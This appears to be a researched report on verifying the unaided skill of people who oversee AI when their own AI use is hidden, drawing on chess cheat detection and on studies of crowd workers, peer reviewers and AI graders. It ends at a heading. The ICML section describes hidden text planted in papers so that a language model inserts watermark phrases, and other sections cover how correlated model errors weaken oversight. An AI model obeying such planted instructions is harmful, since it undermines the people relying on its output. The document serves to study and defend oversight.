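# Verifying the expertise of people who oversee AI when their own AI use cannot be seen: lessons from chess

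## What has to be verified, and why hidden help matters

Companies that build AI systems rely on overseers, the people who grade, label, review or supervise the systems' work. Some overseers, called evaluators, label training examples or grade a model's answers. Others review code, research results or the actions of AI agents. Employers pay overseers for their own skill, but many overseers can now give the question to an AI and hand in its answer. AI help is undisclosed assistance if the person was not allowed to use it or did not report it. Competitive chess has dealt with the same problem for two decades, and its methods and mistakes are the main source of experience in verifying a person's own skill.

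Mercor, a San Francisco company, hires professionals to grade AI work. Hornstein and Weinberg report in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs do this kind of grading. According to Angelo (2026), in *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills,’* contractors score an AI's attempt at a small task, such as a legal brief or a financial memo, against a detailed rubric. The work is fully remote and pays up to $150 an hour, and the company said it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. An AI interviews applicants, and Mercor staff then review the interviews.

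Suppose a lawyer who takes such a job grades briefs at home. The lawyer could read each brief and score it, or paste the brief and the rubric into a chatbot and copy its score. A score of four out of five would look the same either way. *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that Mercor has caught some contractors using AI to rate AI outputs. The company requires contractors to run time-tracking software.

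More and more work inside AI developers depends on checks of this kind. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development, up from 1% in March, though no part of the work ran fully autonomously. The figures appear in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story about Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. People still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in November 2026. But AI can now help with those judgements too. In an internal Anthropic experiment on difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, as reported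 in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A researcher who supervises Claude and is unsure about a result can easily ask Claude for a second opinion.

### Three claims about an overseer

An employer who calls the lawyer "qualified" could mean any of three things. The first is unaided skill, meaning that the lawyer grades briefs well without AI help. The second is that the lawyer graded this particular batch of briefs unaided. The third is that the lawyer and an AI assistant together produce accurate grades.

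None of these implies another. A lawyer can pass a supervised test in March, observed and without devices or outside help, and then copy from a chatbot in April. A conscientious novice can work alone and grade badly. Someone with little legal knowledge and a strong AI can hand in accurate grades for months, until they have to grade a kind of brief that the AI gets wrong. Each also needs different evidence. The March test is good evidence of the lawyer's unaided skill but almost no evidence of how they worked in April. A high accuracy score in April doesn't show how much of the accuracy came from the lawyer.

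Working unaided matters most when a person's answer is used as the standard. A developer measuring how often its model is right needs reference answers that did not come from the model. A study comparing AI with human professionals needs the professionals' own work, or it ends up comparing one AI with another. Human preferences used as a training signal also need to be the raters' own, because if raters copy their grades from the model, training reinforces the judgments it already makes.

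People who have to take over when the AI fails, or decide whether to overrule it, need to be skilled without AI. They may use it routinely without harm, provided they could do the work without it. Performing well with AI is enough where somebody can test the result separately, for example when code has to pass tests that another team wrote beforehand.

Some would go further and say that only assisted performance is worth certifying. They argue that professionals will have AI available in every real job, so testing them without it is like testing accountants without spreadsheets, and that the buyer wants accurate grades. Chess offers some support. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo who analyses suspected cheating, told the Los Angeles Times (*A top expert on chess cheating explains*) that teams of a human and a computer made better moves than computers alone in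 tournaments from 2005 to 2008. Newer evidence also suggests that the person still matters. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. People made most of the planning decisions in these sessions, and Claude did more work per instruction for people with more domain expertise.

The chess result is old, and engines have improved enormously since. More importantly, both settings have a test outside the partnership of whether the work was good, since the game is won or lost and the code runs or fails. When someone is hired to evaluate an AI's work, that person is often the only outside test. A check adds information only to the extent that its errors are independent of the errors of the system being checked. If the lawyer's score repeats what the AI would have said about its own brief, the employer has paid for a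 judgment it could have got from the AI directly.

This reply allows for assistance but makes disclosure important. An employer needs to know which model the lawyer consulted to avoid counting one opinion as two. The employer can then discount the grade or choose a different model for the second opinion.

### What a dependent check is worth

An AI that is wrong on 10% of items makes 100 errors in 1,000 items. An independent reviewer who catches 80% of those errors leaves 20, or 2% of all items.

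Suppose the reviewer now follows the same AI on half the items, and the AI endorses its own errors. All 50 wrong items in that half pass. In the other half, the reviewer catches 40 of the 50 wrong items and misses 10. In total, 60 wrong items remain, or 6% of all items. That is three times as many as before, although the reviewer is just as skilled and did half the work honestly. An employer who had measured the reviewer's 80% catch rate in a supervised test would still expect 2%.

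The example assumes that the reviewer asks the AI for help on a random half of the items. If reviewers ask for help on the items they find hard, and the AI also errs more often on those, more than 6% will remain.

A formula shows what the result depends on. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer catches when working alone, *f* the share of items on which the reviewer follows an AI, and *s* the chance that the AI they consult will pass a wrong item as correct. Then

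remaining errors = *e* × [(1 − *f*)(1 − *c*) + *f* × *s*].

With *s* = 1, this gives the 6% above. With *s* = 0.2, the consulted AI is as good a check as the person, and the result returns to 2%. With *s* below 0.2, secret help would reduce the number of missed errors. So the harm from hidden help, at least as measured by missed errors, depends on *s*, and in particular on whether an AI other than the one under review would make the same mistakes.

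### How far AI models share their errors

Language models share many of their errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Pairs agreed 60% of the time among 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers controlled for company and, where known, shared architecture. Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

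Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked at the same problem from the judge's side. Raw agreement is misleading as a measure of similarity, because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. The researchers therefore subtracted the agreement expected from accuracy alone and divided by the most that could remain:

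similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A similarity of zero means that the models agree no more than independent models with the same accuracy would. Nine judge models then marked free-text answers as right or wrong from their own knowledge. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that correlation reflects real quality, since better models also resemble good judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 across the nine judges but remained statistically significant for each. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

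Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The tasks were multiple-choice, and the study did not establish what caused the correlation. The models are also old now.

Newer models show the pattern more strongly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Ten smaller open-weight judges, with a correlation of about 0.21, provided roughly as much statistical evidence as 3.5 independent ones. That figure comes from *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*), where *n*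 is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors.

These figures allow a rough guess at *s*. If two judges each err 8% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.56, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Putting *s* = 0.6 into the worked example leaves 4% of items wrong, compared with 1.4% if the second AI's errors were independent. The guess is rough because Hossain and colleagues compared judges with each other, not with the model that wrote the answer. Still, it suggests that a reviewer who secretly consults a rival company's model removes much of the check's benefit, though less than one who asks the same model again.

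Using another type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of grading model and found that the two kinds also made correlated errors, even with each vendor's higher-tier models. Possible causes include shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference grades, but the data could not distinguish among them.

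Independence is no substitute for accuracy, however. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of the leading judges and the small open-weight ones correlated at only 0.07, so adding the small judges to a panel brought in a lot of independent evidence. Yet on one dataset, a majority vote of just the three top judges was right more often (93.3%) than a vote of the mixed panel (91.5%). Similarly, an unaided human who grades poorly may be less useful than an AI, no matter how independent the human's errors are. Human errors are not guaranteed to be independent either. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image classifiers trained on more data made mistakes more like those of people. An employer would also have to measure the reviewer's catch rate, which was 80% in the example.

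### Why chess is a fair comparison

A chess engine is a program that searches possible moves and values each one in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A move that worsens a player's position by 100 centipawns is about as bad as giving away a pawn.

Engines are far stronger than any person. Chess measures strength by the Elo rating, a number computed from results against rated opponents. For a player rated *Δ* points above an opponent, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

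1 / (1 + 10^(−*Δ*/400)).

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 75%. *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2023) put experts at 2000–2200 and typical grandmasters at 2400–2600, with Magnus Carlsen the only human above 2800. The engine Stockfish was rated 3544. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2800 would score between one and two points in a hundred games against it. This comparison is approximate because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines.

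Ordinary code on a phone can beat anyone alive, Regan told the Los Angeles Times, and for some top players advice on a move or two would be enough to win. A human could have found the move an engine suggests, and strong players often do, so a single move can't show whether the player had help. Nor can a single grade or comment on a piece of code show whether the reviewer copied it.

Hidden AI help can look different in grading than in chess. A chess engine outplays everyone, so its help shows up, if at all, as play that is too good. But the three leading AI judges that were right about 92% of the time on one dataset were right 71% of the time on another, about safety, so an evaluator who copies from them could look better than an honest expert, worse, or no different.

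Chess investigators start by assuming that the player played honestly at their usual strength. They keep this assumption, called the null hypothesis, unless the evidence against it is strong enough. They then ask how surprising the games would be if it were true. Suppose an honest player of a given rating would be expected to choose the engine's top-ranked move in 50 of 100 positions, with a standard deviation of 5, and the player under investigation chooses it in 60. The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a result exceeds the one expected from honest play, here (60 − 50)/5 = 2. An honest player would do at least that well about once in 44 attempts.

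A 1-in-44 result happens often when many people play. A threshold of 2 would flag about 23 of every 1,000 honest players, and these are false positives. Regan compares this to golf, where a hole in one is rare for any one player but happens regularly when 10,000 golfers tee off. A badly built test produces even more false positives. In Regan's first case, the 2006 world championship match, Veselin Topalov's manager published figures suggesting that Vladimir Kramnik had copied a chess program. Regan could not reproduce most of them, and found that the tool behind them was heavily biased towards finding cheating.

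How likely a flagged player is to have cheated also depends on the base rate, the share of people in a given setting who cheat. If 5 players in 1,000 cheat and the test catches all of them, it still flags more than four honest players for every cheater.

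## Undisclosed AI use by evaluators and reviewers: how common it is and how it has been detected

Estimates of the share of people who use AI against the rules or without disclosing it range from under 2% to more than 80%, depending on who is doing the work and what investigators can record. Researchers have most closely studied crowd workers, who do small paid jobs online, and scientists who peer-review papers. There are far fewer figures for contractors who grade AI systems.

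### Crowd workers

In June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT came out, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West reran an older task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They paid workers one dollar to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words, and collected 46 distinct summaries from 44 workers. Other workers had done the same task before ChatGPT existed, so the researchers could compare the new summaries with ones known to be written by people.

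The researchers mainly used a text classifier, a program that estimates the probability that an AI wrote a passage. They trained it on the original abstracts, 128 of the older human summaries and 320 summaries by ChatGPT. It then classified summaries it had not seen with 99% accuracy, or 97% when the abstracts were also new to it. Of the 46 new summaries, 21 (46%) scored above a 50% probability of being AI-written, and 15 (33%) scored above 98%. These two percentages form the published estimate of 33–46%. Because the sample was so small, the 95% confidence intervals are wider than that range, running from 20% to 45% for the stricter cut-off and from 31% to 61% for the looser one.

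The web page also logged every keystroke, copy and paste, which gave a partial check on the classifier. Workers typed five of the 46 summaries from start to finish and pasted something into the other 41. The classifier labelled all five typed summaries as human. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a classifier that wrongly flagged as many as 45% of honest summaries would still have a 5% chance of getting all five right. Pasting alone was not good evidence of AI use, because many workers had pasted pieces of the abstract. Stronger evidence came from 13 pasted summaries that shared almost no wording with the abstract. The classifier marked 10 of them as AI-written, which suggests that the pasted text came from a chatbot.

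A month later the group tried to prevent AI use. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) moved the task to Prolific, a platform built for researchers. The group estimated that about a third of 168 workers used AI when the instructions did not mention it. They then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. Some versions asked for a summary in the worker's own words, and others banned AI and warned that the researchers would be monitoring. Some also made AI harder to use by showing the abstract as an image or blocking copy and paste.

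An estimated 27.6% of workers used AI when they were not asked to avoid it and nothing made it harder to use. The explicit ban alone lowered this to 24.0%, and blocking pasting alone to 24.1%. The milder request had no clear effect. Combining the ban with blocked pasting lowered the rate to 15.8%, and combining it with the image worked equally well. These strictest combinations cut AI use by a little over 40%, but roughly one worker in six still used it after reading a ban and a warning.

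Prevention also had drawbacks. Blocking copy and paste removes the paste record, one of the better signs of AI use. Among summaries that the classifier judged human, those written under the explicit ban kept fewer of the abstract's essential terms, so the ban seems to have made honest work slightly worse. AI-written summaries kept 40% of these terms and human ones kept 31%, so an employer who rewarded workers on that measure would have rewarded AI use.

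Asking people afterwards whether they used AI identifies only some of those who did. The researchers promised workers that an honest answer would not affect their pay. They also ran two strict checks, one for summaries finished faster than a person could plausibly read and type, and one for traces of ChatGPT's web page in pasted text. Of the 31 workers these checks caught, 11 admitted using AI.

### Survey panels and device records

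By 2025, the choice of platform affected AI use more than any instruction did. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. Among participants given the same five-minute version, their detection rules flagged 8% on Prolific (4 of 50) and 84% on Mechanical Turk (41 of 49) for AI use. Everyone had an approval rating above 98% from earlier jobs, so a good record did not rule out AI use. The earlier survey studies they review, which used several different methods, mostly found rates of AI use between 21% and 45%.

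On Prolific, a polite request not to use AI reduced the number flagged from four in 50 to none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting, but estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used AI. The answers also got worse in other ways. About 29% of responses were useless, such as a bare "yes" to an open question, and 14% had no keystroke record, which suggests that those participants had interfered with the page.

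A single copy or paste in the device records is weak evidence of AI use, since 31% of all responses in Xu and Malkin's study contained one. Xu and Malkin looked for people who copied survey text out and pasted new text in, or who pasted an answer to every open question. This rule can wrongly flag someone who drafts in a separate program.

Frequent switching between browser tabs was a weak signal of AI use. A rule based on it agreed with the paste-and-admission rules for 79.9% of the 199 participants. But those rules had flagged 46 people, so a test that never flagged anyone would have agreed for 77%. The switching rule missed some suspected users and flagged participants the other rules had not. People switch tabs for many innocent reasons.

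Completion time did not reliably identify AI users either. Suspected users took a median of about ten minutes to complete the survey, compared with six for other respondents, but the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who works impossibly fast may well have had help, but a normal or slow time is not evidence that a person worked without it.

Xu and Malkin did not know who had used AI, so these error rates measure only how well one ground for suspicion agrees with another. Also, 41 of the 46 suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, which had quality problems long before chatbots, so comparing suspected users with everyone else largely means comparing two platforms.

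AI agents that fill in a whole survey will make detection harder. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, tested existing text detectors on real human answers and on AI answers to the same three surveys. The detectors easily spotted simple AI use, but did little better than chance when an agent answered throughout as one consistent person. Agents still behaved differently from people across a whole questionnaire. By combining several of these differences, the researchers raised the average detection score by 0.14 over the best text detector, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

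### Peer review and the text classifiers

Peer reviewers resemble expert evaluators more closely than survey participants do, because they read difficult technical work, assess it in writing and score it. The data on peer reviewers are also unusually good, because some conferences publish every review.

The 2026 rules of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, let reviewers use AI for spelling and grammar but required them to disclose any use and take responsibility for the output. In November 2025 Pangram, a company that sells an AI-text detector, ran its program on all the reviews. Emi (2025) reported in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated and that more than half showed some AI involvement. As a control, Pangram ran the same program on the conference's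 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT. The program labelled none of them fully AI-generated and about one in 1,000 lightly AI-edited.

Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, found a similar pattern with a separate classifier, trained on 2021 reviews and on imitations written by a single AI model. Among sampled ICLR reviews, it flagged 2 of 3,824 from 2022 and 2023, 7% from 2024 and 20% from 2025. It also flagged 12% of 2025 reviews for the journal *Nature Communications*. Few of these later flags can be ordinary false positives, because the classifier rarely flagged reviews from before AI use became common.

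Reviews that a person wrote and an AI then tidied are harder to classify. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, built a test set of 50,156 reviews of known origin. It combined 3,499 human reviews from 2017 or earlier with versions that AI models produced using varying amounts of human input. Pangram's detector recognised 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews, and GPTZero recognised 95.8%. Pangram mislabelled none of the untouched human reviews as AI-written, and GPTZero mislabelled 1%. These results may overstate the accuracy of both products, because their training data could have included the old reviews.

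When an AI had only polished a human review, Pangram labelled it "AI" 3.1% of the time and GPTZero 3.4%, even though both products offer a "mixed" label. Reviews translated by an AI model caused false alarms at similar rates, so reviewers who are less comfortable writing in English are at greater risk of being falsely flagged. Saha and colleagues point out that a 3% error rate at a conference with 75,000 reviews could mean 2,250 false accusations. That total assumes every review was polished with AI, but even a tenth as many false accusations would be a serious problem.

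Saha and colleagues also argue that Pangram's 21% probably includes reviews with real human input. If 3% of AI-polished reviews are wrongly flagged as AI-written, polishing would explain only about three of the 21 percentage points, even if every reviewer had done it. The true share could be larger, because models often add their own points when a request to polish is loosely worded, and the detectors flag those reviews more often. Other reviewers may have jotted down their own criticisms and had an AI write them up. The estimate is therefore good evidence that AI wrote the text of very many reviews, but weaker evidence about whether the reviewer or the AI made the judgments in them.

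An average error rate also doesn't show whether the errors are concentrated on particular people. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, note that a person who naturally writes in a style typical of AI will repeatedly set off a style-based detector. An employer who ran such a detector over 200 pieces of that person's work might collect dozens of flags and mistake them for overwhelming evidence, when they all came from one habit of style. People also pick up phrases from the AI text they read, so a classifier checked against writing from 2017 may make more mistakes on human writing from 2026.

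### Hidden instructions at ICML 2026

Rao and colleagues proposed a test that does not depend on writing style. The organisers hide text in the paper under review that a human reader will not see but that instructs a language model to include a particular phrase in its review. If a reviewer gives the file to a chatbot and submits the result, the phrase serves as a watermark. In the researchers' experiments, the most reliable kind of phrase, an invented citation, appeared in 98.6% of AI-written reviews.

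The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used a version of this in 2026. Some reviewers worked under a ban on all AI use. Others could use AI to understand a paper and polish their text, but not to judge the paper. Nobody who strongly preferred the second policy had to accept the first. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), who include the conference's chairs, explain that they drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. They found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. A person checked every case. The conference then rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 of these reviewers, who had been reviewing as a condition of submitting their own work.

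Choosing the hidden phrases at random protects honest reviewers from false accusations. Their writing has no way of systematically matching a randomly chosen pair, and the chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion. The chairs put the probability of wrongly flagging at least one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban at one in 10,000. By comparison, a classifier that wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 honest reviews would be expected to make about five false accusations over 53,000 of them. The main innocent explanation left was that a reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it, which the manual check was meant to catch.

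However, the test misses a great deal. In trials before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time, but the chairs wrote that the method was easy to get around and might catch only the most careless use. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it missed, using Pangram's detector on a sample of the conference's reviews and an anonymous survey sent to reviewers in July 2026.

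| Measure | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who said they had used AI | 22.5% | 91.5% |
| Reviews that Pangram classed as AI-written or mixed (reviewers assigned at random) | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The first row counts reviews and the second counts people. The hidden phrases caught between 4% and 5% of the reviewers under the ban. The survey left out everyone the conference had caught, so the 22.5% who admitted AI use had all gone undetected. Many may have used AI only to improve their wording, which broke the rule but would not normally carry the phrases into the review. Nearly all reviewers in the second column's group said they had used AI, often to understand the paper, but the phrases appeared in only 2.9% of reviews.

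The true rate of AI use under the ban is harder to establish. The survey probably understates it, since people had reason to keep quiet even when anonymous, and only 1,486 of the roughly 20,000 people eligible took part. Pangram's figure includes reviews with light editing and may include some human writing that has come to sound like AI. But Pangram raised no false alarms on the older human reviews, so error alone is unlikely to explain a figure above 50%. Probably at least a fifth of reviewers, and perhaps as many as half, broke a rule they had accepted.

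Kim and colleagues compared reviewers who had been willing to work under either the ban or the looser policy and whom the conference had randomly assigned to one. The ban raised the share of reviews that Pangram classed as human-written from 35% to 48%. Under the looser policy, 36.5% of surveyed reviewers admitted at least one forbidden use, such as asking an AI for a paper's strengths and weaknesses. Respondents blamed their workload, time pressure and uncertainty about what was allowed.

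The experiment also provides some evidence on whether AI use changes reviewers' scores. At ICLR, Emi had found that reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. But lenient or hurried reviewers may also be more likely to use AI. At ICML, reviewers under the two policies gave the same papers almost identical scores, differing on average by 0.002 on a six-point scale. AI could still affect scores, because the ban changed the way people wrote only about one review in eight. The comparison would therefore show only about an eighth of any average shift in those reviews' scores.

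### Contractors who grade AI

Nothing as careful exists for paid AI trainers and graders. Mercor did not say how many contractors it has caught. The trade publication Outsource Accelerator reports that Mercor's time-tracking software is meant to prevent such AI use, but the survey results on completion time give little reason to think that tracking hours alone would do much to prevent it. Kim and colleagues cite a broader survey of 48,340 people, in which about half of employees reported using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy, and more than half reported concealing AI use and presenting its output as their own.

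Companies that hire graders online even have difficulty knowing who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an undercover investigation into the sale of accounts on AI-training platforms, including Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific. Outlier, part of the data company Scale AI, pays more in rich countries than in poor ones, so a worker in Kenya can earn more by using an account that belongs to someone in Spain or Canada and splitting the pay with them. One man asked a reporter for Spanish identity details to open such an account. Another said he ran a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud.

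The platforms check identity by collecting each applicant's name, address, phone number, photo identification and tax details. In a statement to AlgorithmWatch, Outlier said it also watches for suspicious behaviour while people work, but it did not answer whether it can be certain that the person who signed up is the one doing the tasks. If someone else later takes over the account, the company still has the original holder's qualifications on file, while the grades come from the new user, who may or may not be using AI.

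Nobody has published a reliable count of traded accounts. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* identified at least 100 Facebook groups offering them, of which about 40 have been removed. Advertisements are a poor guide to the number of accounts in use because some sellers are swindlers. AlgorithmWatch's reporters paid one of them $100 and received nothing. The platforms' fraud checks may also shut out honest workers, such as people who are travelling, but Outlier's statement gave no figures for either correct or mistaken account closures.

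### Help that leaves no trace

All of these methods work only if the AI's words reach the finished text or the person's device records something unusual. Peer reviewers and survey participants write paragraphs that investigators can examine, but much AI evaluation produces only a number or a choice between two answers. If a lawyer reads a chatbot's verdict on a brief elsewhere and then enters a score of four out of five, there is no pasting to detect and no text for a classifier to analyze.

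The studies themselves have this limit. Xu and Malkin could examine how people wrote their open answers, but could not tell whether anyone had used AI for the multiple-choice questions. One ICML reviewer admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment." If that reviewer then wrote the review unaided, the text would be entirely human even though the AI had influenced the score.

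That leaves the employer with only the grades. To learn anything from them, the employer would have to predict what grades an honest evaluator of known skill would have given. Chess investigators, who usually have only a list of moves, rely on this kind of prediction. Even a perfect prediction could not distinguish a person from an AI that gives nearly the same grades.

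## How chess measures whether moves are too good for the player

Kenneth Regan's system is an expected-performance model. It predicts how well an honest player of a given rating would have handled the positions in a set of games, then measures how far the real moves exceed that prediction. "I model a natural player, someone who plays honest," Regan told the University at Buffalo's *Your Colleagues* (2020). The International Chess Federation (FIDE) pays him to monitor tournaments, and he has analysed more than a million games since 2020, according to TIME's *A Cheating Scandal Has Rocked the Chess World*.

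### Why raw match rates mislead

A simpler method, move-matching, counts how often a player's moves are the engine's first choice. But match rates differ surprisingly little between weak and strong players. *Arbiters Corner April 2025* (Regan, 2025), a guide for tournament officials, gives expected rates from about 39% for a player rated 1400 to 61% for one rated 2800, the level of the world's best.

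Easy positions account for much of the weaker player's 39%. Lipton (2014) points out in *The problem of catching chess cheaters* that a player in check may have only one legal move. Even a weak player will find it. Suppose 20 positions in every 100 have a forced or obvious best move that both players find. Then the 1400 player finds the best move in only 19 of the other 80 positions, or 24%, and the 2800 player finds it in 41, or 51%.

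A player's match rate depends heavily on the positions they face. *Statistics and Analytics in Chess* (Regan, 2013) estimates that a 2700-rated player would match the engine less than 47% of the time in positions from a tournament between engines, but 64% of the time in positions from the Lone Pine tournaments. That is a difference of about 17 percentage points with no change in skill, while the difference between players rated 1400 and 2800 is 22 points.

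A player can match the engine's moves at a high rate and still score poorly. Grandmaster Le Quang Liem matched the engine on 69.1% of his moves at the 2012 Aeroflot tournament but scored only 3.5 points out of 9. For this reason, Regan rejects fixed rules such as "70% matching means a sanction".

### From move values to probabilities

The full model starts with a chess engine's value for each reasonable move in a position. *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011), which set out the method, left out the first eight turns of each game because players often know opening moves by heart. It also left out repeated positions and those in which one side was more than three pawns ahead.

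Next, the model calculates how much worse each move is than the best one. It adjusts these gaps because people are more careful about small differences when the game is close. Under the 2011 scaling, a move that loses 20 centipawns counts as a gap of 0.18 when the position is level and 0.11 when the player is a pawn ahead.

Two numbers describe the player's skill. Sensitivity, *s*, measures how well the player notices small differences in value, and lower is better. Consistency, *c*, measures how well the player avoids large mistakes, and higher is better. The model takes both from the player's rating, using values fitted to games by many players of that strength. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, gives the probability of each move as

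*p*ⱼ = *p*₁^exp((*δ*ⱼ/*s*)^*c*).

Here *p*₁ is the probability that the player chooses the engine's best move, *p*ⱼ is the probability of move number *j*, and *δ*ⱼ is the scaled gap in value between the two moves. The function exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. If a move is as good as the best one, the gap is zero and exp(0) is 1, so the two moves have the same probability. As the gap grows, the exponent rises above 1, which makes *p*ⱼ smaller because *p*₁ is less than 1. For example, if *p*₁ is 0.5 and the exponent is 3, *p*ⱼ is 0.125. The computer finds the one value of *p*₁ for which the probabilities of all the moves add up to 1.

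Consider a level position with three playable moves, in which one alternative is about 10 centipawns worse than the best move and the other about 65 centipawns worse. The scaled gaps are 0.10 and 0.50. Putting the values of *s* and *c* that Regan and Haworth fitted in 2011 into the formula gives these probabilities:

| Player's rating | Best move | 10 centipawns worse | 65 centipawns worse |
|---|---|---|---|
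| 2700 (*s* = 0.080, *c* = 0.513) | 68% | 31% | 1% |
| 1600 (*s* = 0.168, *c* = 0.436) | 60% | 32% | 8% |

The two players differ by 1,100 rating points, but their chances of matching the engine differ by only eight percentage points. The difference in skill shows up mostly in the bad move, which the weaker player chooses about ten times as often.

If there are only two moves and the wrong one loses about three and a half pawns, the formula gives the 2700 player a 96% chance of finding the right move and the 1600 player 86%. Matching the engine here is weak evidence about either player, and the model accounts for this by giving a match a high probability.

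Later versions of the model also account for moves that look good at first but turn out to be bad. An engine re-evaluates each move as it searches further ahead, and Regan added a term for how a move's value changes during the search, because people fall for these traps. The model now predicts that the player is more likely to choose some inferior move than the best one in about 15% of positions. This change raised the share of moves it predicts correctly by two or three percentage points.

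### From probabilities to a z-score

*Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024) compares the next step to rolling a 1,000-sided die. If a move has a probability of 0.31, it is written on 310 sides. Rolling such a die for every position simulates an honest player's games, and the mathematics of repeated rolls shows how much the number of moves matching the engine's would vary by luck.

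Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, write the resulting score as

*z* = (Σ*m*ᵢ − Σ*r*ᵢ) / √(Σ*r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ)).

The letter *i* numbers the positions, and Σ means the sum over all of them. For each position, *m*ᵢ is 1 if the player chose the engine's top move and 0 if not, so Σ*m*ᵢ is the observed number of matches. The predicted probability of a match, *r*ᵢ, is that position's *p*₁, so Σ*r*ᵢ is the expected number of matches. The square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference between the observed and expected numbers.

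A player rated 2100 is expected to match the engine about 50 times in 100 moves. If every position has a match probability of 0.5, each adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the sum under the square root. That sum is 25, so the standard deviation is 5. A player who matches the engine 65 times has a z-score of (65 − 50)/5 = 3. An honest player would do at least that well about once in 750 attempts.

Over 300 moves, the same player is expected to make 150 matches, with a standard deviation of √75, or 8.7. If the player again matches 65% of the time, that is 195 matches and a z-score of 5.2, which an honest player would reach about once in 10 million attempts. The same match rate is much less likely to occur by luck over three times as many moves. But if the player makes only 15 more matches than expected, as before, the z-score is 1.7, and about one honest player in 24 would do as well.

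Real positions vary in difficulty, which changes the standard deviation. Suppose 20 of the 100 positions have a match probability of 0.95 and the other 80 have a probability of about 0.39. The expected total is still 50, but the standard deviation falls to 4.5 because there is almost no uncertainty about the easy moves. The player's 65 matches now give a z-score of 3.4.

The formula also treats each move as a separate decision, although players often carry out one plan over several moves. Good or bad moves then tend to come in runs, so totals vary more than the formula predicts. To correct for this, *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (Regan, 2022) lowers the z-scores by 10–15%. That would bring the 3.4 back to about 3, and the 5.2 for 300 moves to between 4.4 and 4.7.

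### Three tests on the same moves

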